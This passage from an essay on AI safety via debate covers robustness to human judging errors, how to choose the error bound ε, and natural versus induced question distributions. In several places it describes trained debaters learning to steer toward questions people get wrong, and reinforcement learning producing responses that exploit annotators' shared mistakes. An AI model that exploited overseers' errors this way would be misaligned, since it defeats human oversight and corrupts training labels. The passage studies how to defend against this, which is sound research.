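2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may overrule the humans. The set can make up at most a share ε of the questions, as measured by μ.
3. If the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
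4. The statement counts as established only if Alice still wins.

To see why this helps, suppose Alice's statement is false and her argument works only because humans are wrong about some of the smaller questions. By assumption, the wrong answers make up at most ε of the questions. Bob can therefore replace exactly those answers with the right ones, without having to prove that the humans were wrong, and Alice's argument fails.

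Bob can also overrule correct answers, so the rule will block some true statements. Irving writes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens with realistic limits on the debaters.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates robustness with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Humans judge whether each paper does. If they find that 66 papers support the claim, it takes 17 wrong verdicts to reverse the result. If they find 50, it takes one. Suppose these 99 verdicts are all the questions in μ and ε is 10%, so that Bob can overrule nine. That is enough to reverse the second result but not the first.

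An answer that fails this test needn't count as false. Irving has also suggested that the protocol could detect whether some ε-fraction of human errors would reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if so. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, the output would be "uncertain". But a system that reports uncertainty on most questions wouldn't be very useful.

Horowitz and Manski's bounds apply the same test to labels without a debate. A majority preference survives only if it would still be a majority after the largest plausible share of labels was reversed. (Worst-case data dropping removes labels instead.)

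Robust arguments also take less work to check. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her supporting claims at random to dispute. If Alice says 66 of the 99 papers support her but fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick exposes her about a quarter of the time. Eleven independent picks would expose her more than 95% of the time.

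Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the same property to check a single AI system with no opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to an ε-fraction of the human answers change. If a robust result is wrong, many of the answers must be wrong, so a few spot checks are likely to find one. A result that isn't robust may depend on every answer, in which case the checker has to check them all.

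These spot checks compare the AI system's claims with human judgement, so they can't reveal when that judgement is wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote of several people. That should reduce random errors, but seven people who all trust a dead link will still give the same wrong answer.

### How large should ε be?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about humans that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer in a debate have no known correct answers to check theirs against. For example, a developer can measure how often annotators misjudge arithmetic, but not how often they misjudge whether a research plan is wise.

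Dai also doubted that many important statements would survive Bob's objections. His analogy replaces the humans with a perfect source of answers about which computer programs eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but every possible program counts equally in μ. The answers relevant to that one program are such a tiny fraction that Bob can overrule all of them and stay within his limit. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her case without help.

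The same could happen with human answers. If μ covers a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the answers to 10,000 of them. A debate about the safety of one drug might depend on only 200 of those questions. Dai said he wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and noted that it assumes Bob chooses his set after seeing the question under debate. Bob does see the question first in the practical version of the protocol that Irving outlines.

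Irving replied with two methods for setting ε. The first is to compare ordinary human answers with higher-effort ones, such as those from teams with more expertise and more time. This method requires knowing μ, which he admits is hard. It amounts to the audit described earlier and has the same weakness. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the expert team makes the same mistake on 2%, the comparison finds only 3%. If the experts are right whenever the two differ, the measured rate is a lower limit on the ordinary judges' error rate, but the protocol requires an upper limit.

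His second method sets ε by what is "competitive" rather than by what is safe. The developer raises ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lowers it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing".

The second method justifies using the strongest protection that doesn't substantially reduce useful work. If a value of 2% barely reduces it, there is little reason to settle for 1%. But the method doesn't show that humans are wrong on at most 2% of the questions, because the point at which useful work suffers depends on how fragile the arguments are, not on how often people err. If the true error rate is 5%, a false conclusion can pass every test at 2%. Similarly, the discard fraction that works best isn't an estimate of the noise rate.

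Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple, since people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Some of these conditions mostly produce random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A developer could set a different ε for different working conditions, as the discard fraction can vary between topics.

### Which questions count?

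An error rate is always measured over some set of questions. Irving distinguishes the *natural* distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, from the *induced* distribution, the questions that come up once debaters have trained to win, and the two can be very different.

Suppose people get 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, which is 10,000. If trained debaters draw 40% of their questions from those 10,000, people will be wrong on at least 40% of the questions in the debates. The error rate rises because the debaters have learned which questions people get wrong, even though human judgement hasn't changed. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety.

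The choice of distribution matters for Bob's limit too. If he can overrule the humans on only 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can't correct errors on 40% of them. If his limit is 1% of ordinary questions, he can correct all 10,000 errors, but he could also overrule most of the other answers that a debate depends on, which is Dai's second objection. The developer could instead assume that people are wrong on at most 1% of the questions that come up in debates. The limit and the assumption would then match, but the assumption is much less plausible, because the debaters have an incentive to choose questions that people get wrong.

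Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording what they ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. The share of wrong answers remains an assumption under both distributions.

The limit is hard to enforce because Bob's full list of questions would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The developer can ask Cliff whether Bob would overrule the human answer to any question, then reset Cliff so that he can't adapt his replies. The developer samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many of the human answers. However, Cliff has to work out his objections before the debate has developed, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

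Training on preference labels creates the same gap between distributions, because reinforcement learning produces new responses, including some that exploit the annotators' shared mistakes. A 4% error rate among the original undisputed labels may therefore be a poor guide to how often people would misjudge the new responses. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly recommends that, before using debate to produce training labels for a new kind of question, you check that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

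A developer can look for shared mistakes by having better-informed judges recheck undisputed labels on the trained model's own responses without seeing the original verdicts. If 100 rechecks turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. It could be even higher if the new judges, like the original annotators, don't click the links.
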